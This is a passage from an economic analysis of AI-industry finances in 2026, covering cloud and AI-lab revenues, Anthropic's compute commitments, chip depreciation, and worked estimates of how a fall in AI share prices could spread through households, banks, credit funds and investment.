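| Amazon (AWS) | $46.0bn | 39% in a year | $17.8bn profit |
| Microsoft (Azure) | $33.2bn | 48% in a year | Not reported separately |
| Alphabet (Google Cloud) | $30.7bn | 103% in a year | $11.1bn profit |
| Anthropic | $17.0bn | Twelvefold in a year | $0.6bn loss |
| OpenAI | $10.0bn | Nearly 50% in a quarter | $10.9bn loss, before stock-based pay |

Adding up the rows would count the laboratories' payments to the cloud companies twice. Google Cloud's growth also isn't directly comparable with Azure's, because it includes sales of AI chips that customers install in their own data centres, as 鲍 explains in *谷歌云逼近微软Azure，但微软赢得“财报日大考”*.

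Together, the three cloud businesses took in $39bn more than in the same quarter of 2025, an increase of $157bn at a yearly rate. Some of that growth would have happened without AI. Amazon expects AWS's revenue to grow by more than 40% in each of 2027 and 2028, which would take it from $184bn a year to about $360bn.

OpenAI's loss shrank relative to its revenue, from $1.50 for every dollar of sales in the second quarter to $1.09 in the third. Its costs still rose by more than its sales, about $4.1bn against $3.3bn. Stock-based pay, which the published loss leaves out, came to another $2.6bn. Neither the loss nor the stock-based pay shows how much cash OpenAI used. Investors also have reason to be careful with its forecasts. In October the company put its annualised revenue, a projection of a year's sales from its current pace, at about $50bn, while four times its third-quarter revenue is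 $40bn. The $50bn figure was $20bn less than the company had told investors a month earlier, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026).

Anthropic is much closer to making a profit. It had an operating profit of $974m in the second quarter and a loss of $567m in the third. It blamed the loss mainly on $5bn of computing bought under short-term contracts, which cost far more than its long-term ones, and a $2bn non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Excluding stock-based pay and the donations, its profit margin was 15%, down from 19%, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

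Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of the year was much larger, at $104bn, but AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) attributes $94bn of it to an accounting adjustment. Anthropic had borrowed through convertible notes, which lenders can exchange for shares. As the company's value rose, so did the value of the notes, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company.

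### Anthropic's $900bn of commitments

Anthropic disclosed $895.4bn of future purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, in a filing on 2 November 2026. Eight days later it raised the total to $900.9bn, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The total excludes another $150bn to $175bn of estimated payments for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

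Half of the $900.9bn Anthropic owes for computing falls due after 2030. It owes $70.7bn in the year to September 2027, slightly more than its annualized third-quarter revenue of $68bn. From then until the end of 2030 it owes about $381bn, an average of $117bn a year. If computing took 60% of revenue, Anthropic would need revenue averaging about $195bn a year to cover that, nearly three times its third-quarter pace.

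That target is modest for a company that grew twelvefold in a year, but growth has slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Some contracts also require Anthropic to pay for capacity it doesn't use. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, has said the company plans for growth near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, a level it should beat about nine times in ten.

Anthropic also has plenty of cash for the first few years. It had access to $146.6bn in September, including a credit line. Its listing then raised another $93.5bn, with $81.3bn from the main offering and $12.2bn from an additional 147m shares that the banks running the sale had an option to buy (Anthropic, 2026). Together, these sums are more than three times what it owes in the first year.

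### How fast revenue would have to grow

Anthropic and OpenAI together had revenue of $27bn in the third quarter, or $108bn at a yearly rate. Adding the $180bn implied by Bernstein and Cummings' estimate gives $288bn. That total is less than half of the $600bn a year that Cahn's calculation requires over a five-year life, though it counts some money twice and leaves out smaller AI companies.

If the two laboratories kept growing by 47% a quarter, their revenue alone would pass $600bn a year by the end of 2027, or by the end of 2028 at half that rate. But investors at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz expect hyperscalers to spend more than $1tn in 2027, according to 董, in *顶尖风投a16z*. By Cahn's method, that would add another $400bn a year to the revenue needed.

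### Cash flow and debt

Hyperscalers can spend ahead of their revenue as long as they have cash or willing lenders. Free cash flow, the cash from operations minus capital expenditure, shows how much of their own money is left. In the year to September 2026, Amazon's operations produced $168.3bn and it spent about $210.7bn on property and equipment, so its free cash flow was −$42.4bn, down from $14.8bn a year earlier. Alphabet's was −$9.1bn in the third quarter, its second negative quarter in a row. Microsoft's was still positive at $18.6bn, though 27% lower than a year before.

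Brill compares the five hyperscalers' debt with their earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation (EBITDA), a common measure of how much debt a company can carry. Since the end of 2024, their debt has grown by $365bn and their yearly EBITDA by $323bn. The new debt equals about 14 months of the additional earnings, which is a light burden. Brill expects the group's free cash flow to bottom out at about −$200bn in 2027 and turn positive by 2029.

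That forecast assumes EBITDA grows 30% a year from 2026 to 2029, more than doubling. At 20% a year, EBITDA in 2029 would be about a fifth lower, and the hyperscalers might still be borrowing to build. Brill's debt figure also leaves out the leases and purchase contracts that the Federal Reserve counted separately. And EBITDA excludes depreciation, so it doesn't account for the cost of replacing chips.

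Oracle has the least room for error. Luo reports that it expects positive free cash flow only in the second half of its 2028 financial year, followed by more than $30bn in the 2029 financial year. It also promised to raise no more than $20bn of additional financing before its 2030 financial year. Its shares rose by as much as 13% on the day, which suggests investors had been worried.

Jackson and Liu estimate that the whole build-out could cost about $5tn through 2030, with investment-grade bonds paying for about $2tn. They don't expect a credit crisis, because hyperscalers' finances are among the strongest in the market. However, they find that credit spreads have closely followed free cash flow.

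Low debt shows that the bonds are fairly safe, but not that the data centres will pay for themselves. If AI disappointed, Amazon could still repay its lenders from its shops and older cloud services, while shareholders would bear most of the loss. Aldasoro and colleagues noted in January 2026 that share prices had risen far beyond what debt markets implied about AI companies, and that the boom could last only if the companies met high earnings expectations.

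### How long chips last

A company that buys chips subtracts their cost from its profit gradually, over the years it expects to use them, which is called depreciation. Amazon could therefore report its highest operating margin ever in the same quarter that its free cash flow for the year was deeply negative. Lair (2026) points out in *Big Tech Spent Over $1 Trillion on AI* that much of the recent spending has yet to reduce reported profits.

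Suppose a company spends $60bn on chips that earn $18bn a year after running costs. If it depreciates the chips over six years, depreciation is $10bn a year and the company reports a yearly profit of $8bn. If it uses three years instead, depreciation rises to $20bn a year and the company reports a yearly loss of $2bn.

| Life assumed in the accounts | Actual life | Yearly result, years 1 to 3 | Afterwards | Total |
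|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six years | Six years | $8bn profit | $8bn profit a year for three years | $48bn profit |
| Three years | Six years | $2bn loss | $18bn profit a year for three years | $48bn profit |
| Six years | Three years | $8bn profit | One loss of $30bn | $6bn loss |
| Three years | Three years | $2bn loss | Nothing | $6bn loss |

The assumed life affects when profits appear, but whether there are any profits depends on the actual life. For the first three years, investors can't tell the first row from the third by looking at reported profit.

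Depreciating computing equipment over three years instead of six would have a large effect on hyperscalers' profits. If three quarters of $750bn goes on this equipment, annual depreciation on one year's purchases would rise from about $94bn to $188bn. The $94bn increase is more than a quarter of the growth in EBITDA that Brill reports.

In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused hyperscalers of understating depreciation by $176bn over the following three years, pointing to Nvidia's release of new chips every two to three years. The companies disagree about how long servers last. In 2025 Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its assumption to five and a half years.

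Prices in 2026 favour the longer estimates. Raghu Raghuram, an adviser to Andreessen Horowitz, said that prices for AI chips had fallen and then recovered, which almost never happens. The high price of Anthropic's short-term computing also suggests that owners of existing chips can rent them out profitably. But a shortage raises the value of old chips only while it lasts. Ben Horowitz, a co-founder of the firm, said in the same conversation that the next generation of computing will make most existing data centres obsolete. A rack of servers used to draw 5 to 10 kilowatts, while new racks draw 100 to 150 and need liquid cooling. The firm was promoting a fund that invests in AI infrastructure, so it gains if people believe in both the shortage and the need to rebuild.

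Nobody can yet say how long these chips will stay useful, because hyperscalers bought most of them after the start of 2025. Three years is probably too pessimistic for chips that are in short supply. They will stay useful for six years only if customers keep renting them after two or three better generations have come out.

### Whether cheaper AI shrinks revenue

AI prices are falling, so revenue grows only if use rises fast enough to make up for it. On Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models, use measured in tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) rose nearly 17-fold in a year, and spending by Fortune 500 companies rose nearly sevenfold, 鲍 reports in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*. If other customers' spending grew as quickly, the average price per token fell by about 59%. In that case, use rose far more than the 2.4-fold needed to keep revenue level. Part of the apparent price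 cut may come from customers choosing cheaper models.

Anthropic's accounts give a more direct measure of the effect of price cuts. Lower prices on new models and contract discounts cost it about $600m of revenue between the second and third quarters, while total revenue rose by $5.4bn. The cuts therefore offset about a tenth of the revenue gain from higher use, though lower prices may have caused some of that use.

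Google's search business shows that more use doesn't always bring in proportionally more money. Alphabet said the number of searches was growing at its fastest rate in five years, yet search revenue growth slowed from 17% to 12%. 鲍 reports that queries in Google's AI mode last three times as long as ordinary searches but earn less from advertising.

Torsten Slok of Apollo warned in July 2026 that customers were moving to cheaper models with freely downloadable weights, and that newer models need fewer tokens for the same work. According to 中财网, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, claimed that the company's latest model was 54% more token-efficient at coding. Slok thinks hyperscalers will struggle to meet their 2028 cash-flow targets unless customers use far more tokens in total.

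Whether AI chips pay for themselves depends more on the revenue each chip earns than on the price per token. If better software lets an existing chip process three times as many tokens and the price falls by half, the chip earns 50% more, as long as customers buy the extra tokens. If the price falls by half because a new chip is cheaper to run, the old chip earns half as much for the same work. The industry's revenue could therefore rise as prices fall, and the chips bought in 2025 and 2026 could still never pay for themselves.

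## Working out how a fall in AI assets would spread

A large fall in AI shares would probably do more damage through household spending and cancelled data centres than through banks. AI companies make up 49% of the S&P 500, so a 30% fall in their shares would lower the index by 14.7% even if no other share moved. US households might then cut their spending by about $190bn a year, or 0.6% of US GDP. The sell-off of autumn 2026 reached about three quarters of the size of this example, but the spread on investment-grade bonds hardly changed.

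### Household wealth and spending

The companies in the S&P 500 were worth roughly $70tn at their October peak, so a 14.7% fall would wipe out about $10.3tn. Foreign investors would bear part of that loss. Gita Gopinath, a former deputy head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), estimated in *The crash that could torch $35trn of wealth* (2025) that a crash like the one after 2000 would cost US households about $20tn and foreign investors about $15tn. At the same ratio, US households would bear 57% of the loss in this example, or $5.9tn.

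Chodorow-Reich, Nenov and Simsek (2021), in *Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy*, estimate that people cut their spending by 3.2 cents a year for each dollar they lose on shares. They compared US counties whose residents owned many shares with counties whose residents owned few. When share prices rose, the first group gained more jobs in restaurants, shops and other businesses that serve local customers. There was no such difference in industries that sell to the whole country, which suggests that local shareholders' spending created the extra jobs.

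At 3.2 cents per dollar, a loss of $5.9tn lowers spending by $188bn a year. The table repeats the calculation for larger falls.

| Fall in AI shares | Fall in other shares | Fall in the index | Loss to US households | Fall in yearly spending | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | None | 14.7% | $5.9tn | $188bn | 0.6% |
| 30% | 10% | 19.8% | $7.9tn | $253bn | 0.8% |
| 50% | None | 24.5% | $9.8tn | $314bn | 1.0% |
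| 50% | 20% | 34.7% | $13.9tn | $444bn | 1.4% |

The 3.2-cent figure is uncertain. At 2 cents, the first row would show a fall in spending of $118bn, and at 5 cents, $294bn. Rich households own most of the shares and can keep spending after a loss more easily than others, which is a reason to expect a lower figure. People take a year or two to adjust their spending, so a fall in share prices that reverses within weeks should have little effect.

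These are first-round effects. When shareholders eat out less, waiters lose hours and spend less themselves. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues estimate that a 20% change in share prices changes the country's total wage bill by at least 1.7% and hours worked by at least 0.7% after two years, if the central bank does nothing to offset it. Proportionally, a 14.7% fall would reduce the wage bill by at least 1.2% and hours by at least 0.5%.

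### Cuts in data-centre investment

If the hyperscalers cut their $800bn of annual capital expenditure by a third, they would spend $267bn less, equal to 0.8% of US GDP. The US economy would lose less than that because much of the equipment comes from Asia and some of the data centres are abroad. Buildings account for about a quarter of the cost, or $67bn of the cut. If US companies lost only the spending on buildings, the direct effect would be 0.2% of GDP, so the true figure is probably between 0.2% and 0.8%.

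Growth can slow even if investment doesn't fall. Hyperscalers' spending rose by about $400bn between 2025 and 2026, and only that increase added to growth. If they spent $800bn in 2027, the same as in 2026, data centres would employ as many builders as before but add nothing to growth. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update* (2026) estimates that rising technology investment added about 0.3 percentage points to annualised US growth in the first three quarters of 2025, when spending was much lower.

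Contracts would delay the cuts. Many of the seven companies' $1.9tn of purchase contracts are take-or-pay, which means the buyer must pay even if it doesn't take what it ordered. Projects that have only been announced are easier to drop, so construction might fall a year or more after share prices do.

Other countries would lose export orders. The US and China account for more than three quarters of net demand for imported chips and other AI equipment (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*). In October 2026 the IMF raised its growth forecasts most clearly for the countries that sell this equipment, including South Korea, Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand (Lawder, 2026, *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*). A cut in orders would affect those economies first. South Korea's stock market would also fall, since two chip makers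 probably make up almost half of it.

### Losses at insurers, pension funds and credit funds

Bond investors would lose far less than shareholders. If the spread on AI bonds rose by one percentage point, the price of a ten-year bond would fall by about 8%. The Federal Reserve ties $1.1tn of public debt to advanced computing, so a fall of that size would mean a loss of $88bn, or somewhat more if most of the bonds run for longer than ten years. An insurer that keeps its bonds until they mature gets all its money back unless the borrower defaults.

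Private loans to AI companies came to just over $200bn in January 2026. If borrowers defaulted on a third of that and lenders recovered half of the defaulted amount, the lenders would lose about $33bn. The amount lent has grown since then, though nobody has a reliable figure for how much.

The losses matter more than their size suggests because of who would bear them. Lichtenberg reports Federal Reserve findings that high-yield bond funds, life insurers, business development companies (funds that lend to smaller businesses) and other private lenders hold the riskier parts of data-centre debt. 樊 adds that the largest life insurers have borrowed heavily by historical standards. An insurer with $10 of assets for every dollar of its own capital loses a fifth of that capital when its assets fall by 2%.

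Business development companies were under strain before the sell-off. Their prices had fallen, investors were taking out more than they put in, and some funds were limiting withdrawals. Those limits keep a fund from having to sell its loans at whatever price it can get. But an investor who needs cash and can't get it from a credit fund will sell something else, most likely shares or ordinary bonds, and the trouble then spreads to assets unrelated to AI.

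Pension funds would lose mainly on shares. A fund with 40% of its money in the S&P 500 would lose 5.9% of its assets in the 30% example. Few pension funds have to sell after such a loss, because they owe their payments over decades. Household wealth already includes pensions that depend directly on share prices, so adding pension fund losses to household losses would count some of the money twice.

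### Bank exposure

The Federal Reserve estimates that the largest US banks have close to $1tn of exposure to companies involved in AI. EconoTimes reports that this total covers large technology firms, data-centre developers, special-purpose vehicles for advanced computing, private credit funds and electric utilities. The total is not adjusted for credit risk, so a loan to top-rated Microsoft counts the same as an equally large loan to a developer with one unfinished building.

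The $1tn is therefore a poor guide to how much banks could lose. A 5% loss would be $50bn. In the Federal Reserve's 2025 stress test, 22 large banks would lose about $550bn in total in a severe recession and still have well over the minimum capital. Even a 20% loss on AI lending, or $200bn, would be less than half of that. It would do more damage during a recession, when banks would also be losing money on credit cards and office loans.

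Guarantees from technology companies partly protect the banks. 信報財經新聞's *聯儲局調查:87%受訪者列AI為突出金融穩定風險*, a Hong Kong account of the Federal Reserve's report, explains that circular financing could limit the damage to the financial system because large companies would absorb losses that lenders would otherwise take. These arrangements also expose those companies to larger losses than their balance sheets show. A guarantee from Nvidia would in effect move a loss from a bank to Nvidia's shareholders, many of whom are ordinary savers.

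Private credit funds are the most worrying item on the list, because a bank that lends to one may not know which data centres it is financing. If the funds' loans went bad, banks would lose money only after the funds' own investors had lost most or all of their stake.

Changes in interest rates could offset banks' losses from a fall in AI assets or add to them. Banks still have large unrealised losses on old fixed-rate assets. If AI shares crashed and investors moved into government bonds, long-term interest rates would fall and those losses would shrink. But Vamvakidis and Wu (2026) warn in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* that rising bond yields could bring down AI valuations. In that case banks would lose on their old assets and their AI loans at the same time.

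### Forced selling by investors who have borrowed

An investor who buys shares with borrowed money may have to sell them if their price falls, whatever the investor thinks they are worth. Suppose a hedge fund has $100m of its own, borrows $200m and buys $300m of AI shares, which then fall by 10%.

1. The fund's shares are now worth $270m. It still owes $200m, so its own money has shrunk to $70m.
2. It started with three dollars of shares for each dollar of its own and now has almost four.
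3. If its lender insists on three, it can hold only $210m of shares and has to sell $60m.

A 10% fall has forced the fund to sell 22% of its remaining shares. If other funds hold the same shares, their sales lower the price again, and the calculation has to be repeated.

Hedge funds' borrowing is at its highest since the Federal Reserve began collecting the data in 2013, and a small number of funds do most of it. Hedge funds borrow for many kinds of trade, including trades in government bonds, so a fall in AI stocks would put only part of this borrowing at risk. Vamvakidis and Wu find that investors have also been borrowing to buy AI stocks.

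Investors' debts to their stockbrokers give a rough idea of how much selling a fall could force. In the US, these debts passed $1tn in 2025, according to FINRA, the industry's regulator. If investors held $2tn of shares against $1tn of debt, a fall of 14.7% would leave them with $1.7tn of shares and $0.7tn of their own money. They would have to sell about $290bn of shares to restore the original ratio of shares to debt. Most brokers allow more leeway, so actual sales would be smaller. $290bn is only 0.4% of the S&P 500's peak value, but selling that much within a few days could move prices a lot.

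### Lost venture funding

AI start-ups raised $102bn worldwide in the third quarter of 2026. If that quarterly rate halved, they would have about $200bn a year less to spend. US venture funding fell by around four fifths in the two years after 2000, so a halving is not an extreme assumption.

Start-ups that lose money would run out of cash first. OpenAI depends on investors to cover its heavy losses, while Anthropic raised enough in its listing to last much longer. Smaller start-ups with a year of cash left would have to cut staff and computing almost at once.

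Their cloud suppliers would then lose revenue, and the losses would spread back to the stock market. Vamvakidis and Wu describe an IMF review of 14 circular financing deals since 2023. In these deals, companies provided about $300bn of equity and $650bn of debt and were promised $1.4tn in future revenue, which amounts to 68 cents of financing for every dollar of promised revenue. If a customer in one of these deals gets into trouble, its supplier expects less revenue, the supplier's investment in the customer loses value, and lenders are less likely to be repaid. OpenAI and Anthropic account for about half of the large cloud companies' $2tn of contracted future revenue, so investors would probably mark down the cloud companies' shares as soon as either lab struggled to raise money, long before it missed a payment.

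### Scenarios from the IMF and Gopinath

Few published scenarios deal with AI directly, and they assume very different crashes.

| Source | What it assumes | What it finds |
|---|---|---|
| IMF, October 2025 | A moderate fall in AI shares and tighter credit generally | World growth 0.4% lower in 2026 |
| Gopinath, October 2025 | A US crash as large as the one after 2000 | US consumption growth 3.5 percentage points lower and GDP growth 2 points lower, before any cut in investment |
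| Worked example | A 30% fall in AI shares in October 2026, with other shares unchanged | US spending lower by 0.6% of GDP |

Gopinath's figures agree with the county study. US consumers spend a little over $20tn a year, so a 3.5% drop is a little over $700bn, or about 3.5 cents for each dollar of a $20tn loss. Gopinath's result therefore differs from the worked example almost entirely because of the size of the crash.

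The IMF's result is harder to compare because it covers the whole world. The US makes up about 15% of the world economy in the IMF's weighting, which adjusts for price differences between countries, so a loss of 0.6% of US GDP would lower world output by about 0.1%. Most of the IMF's 0.4% fall in world output must therefore come from weaker investment, tighter credit and losses in other countries. The IMF says the effect is highly uncertain and depends on how financial conditions react.

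The IMF's *Global economy shakes off tariff shock amid tech driven boom* (2026) notes that losses would grow if technology investment fell more sharply, productivity disappointed and share prices dropped further, with the US and Asia worst affected. It puts the possible gain from AI at 0.3% of world activity in 2026, so the loss in even the moderate scenario would be slightly larger.

In its main forecast of October 2026, the IMF predicted world growth of 3.1% that year and 3.4% in 2027. The forecast already assumes that the boom in demand for AI will moderate, so a gentle slowdown in AI spending would be no reason to lower it.

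Central banks are still working on their own scenarios. Kevin Warsh, who chairs the Federal Reserve, said in November 2026 that its staff had begun modelling outcomes ranging from an AI growth boom to an AI disappointment. In December 2025 the Bank of England started an exercise in which private lenders, banks and insurers work out how they would react to a severe worldwide downturn.

### The Federal Reserve's survey

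Staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked 23 people at banks, brokers, investment funds and advisory firms in September and October 2026 what could shock the financial system over the next 12 to 18 months. Twenty of them (87%) mentioned AI, up from 10 of 20 (50%) in the survey published in May.

The 87% includes some contacts who worried that AI companies' profits could disappoint and bring down the market, and others who worried about complicated financing or cyberattacks that use AI. It therefore isn't the share of experts who expect AI shares to crash. A general fall in risky assets, which is closer to a crash in AI shares, came second at 52%, or 12 people.

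The contacts didn't put AI first for severity either. By 樊's account, they thought cyberattacks and unsustainable government debt could have the worst consequences.

The New York Fed picks its contacts, so they aren't a random sample. Even in a random sample, 20 out of 23 would be consistent with a true figure anywhere from about 66% to 97%. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the rise since spring, but the two groups may not have contained the same people. The survey is good evidence that professionals had started to worry about AI, but it doesn't show how likely a crash is, because someone who sees a 5% chance and someone who sees a 60% chance both give the same answer.

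The contacts' explanations may be more useful than the percentages. In autumn 2025 they told the New York Fed that a turn in sentiment about AI could cause large losses in public and private markets, and that a big enough fall could weaken the labour market and tighten credit, according to ABA Banking Journal (2025). The IMF's scenario has much the same chain of events.

### What the autumn sell-off tested

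The Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% on 5 November 2026, to about 12% below its October record, as The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Investors were worried about financing, returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data-centre construction. Chip stocks lost a quarter of their value over October and November, according to *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (24/7 Wall St., 2026). The Nasdaq closed at 24,187 on 4 December (Xinhua, 2026), slightly below its level a month earlier.

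The S&P 500 fell by about 11% from its peak to 20 November, then recovered to about 7% below the peak on 23 November. Other shares seem to have fallen much less than AI shares. If Bianco's 41 companies fell by 18%, roughly halfway between the falls in the Nasdaq and the chip stocks, the rest of the index would have fallen by about 5%. This is only an estimate, because the figures come from different dates, but it suggests that investors were mainly selling AI shares rather than shares in general.

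| Channel | What had happened by early December 2026 | How much of a test it was |
|---|---|---|
| Household spending | At the low point, US households had lost about $4.6tn on S&P 500 shares, enough to lower spending by $146bn a year if it had lasted | Weak, since spending takes a year or two to adjust and much of the loss reversed |
| Investment-grade bonds | The average spread was still a little under 0.8 percentage points | Good for the market as a whole |
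| Weaker AI borrowers | CoreWeave's 2031 bonds traded at about 74 cents on the dollar | Good, and the result was bad |
| New share sales | Anthropic raised $81.3bn, and its shares began trading the day before the index's low | Good for one famous company |
| Venture funding | The latest quarterly totals end in September | None |

The Federal Reserve's reassuring findings on bond spreads, published on 13 November, use information only up to 28 October, before the steepest falls. Brill's figure for the end of November is better evidence. According to Brill, AI companies could still borrow then, but on worse terms.

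Anthropic's record listing is the clearest sign that funding was still available, but Anthropic is unusual because it is growing so fast. Small start-ups seeking a second round of funding raise money from different investors, and data on their fundraising in October and November won't be available until early 2027.

The fall was probably too short and too small to set off large-scale forced selling or to make the hyperscalers revise their building plans. In this case, trouble in AI shares did not immediately spread to safer bonds.

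### The case for calm

John Williams of the New York Fed argued in August 2026 that the companies behind the boom are profitable and have little debt. If so, most losses would fall on shareholders, who can lose money without defaulting on anything. The market crash after 2000 destroyed trillions of dollars of wealth without causing a banking crisis.

US banks report capital close to record levels. Households are also in better shape than before the 2008 crisis. 樊 reports that their debt is below its long-run median relative to GDP and that most homeowners own a large part of their home outright. People who lose money on shares are therefore less likely to lose their houses as well. However, late payments on car loans are well above normal.

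The low spread on investment-grade bonds is the weakest of these arguments. Spreads show what investors expect, and investors can be wrong. Spreads were about 0.9 percentage points in early 2007, shortly before the worst financial crisis in decades. The level in late November 2026 shows only that investors weren't worried about most large borrowers.

Central banks may also have less room to cut interest rates than they had in 2001, when the Federal Reserve lowered its main rate from 6.5% to 1.75% within a year. The war in the Middle East has kept oil above $100 a barrel, and the IMF expects world inflation of 4.7% in 2026 and 4.1% in 2027. If AI shares crashed while prices were still rising that fast, rate cuts could add to inflation, so central banks would find it harder to prevent the 1.2% fall in wages that the county study implies.
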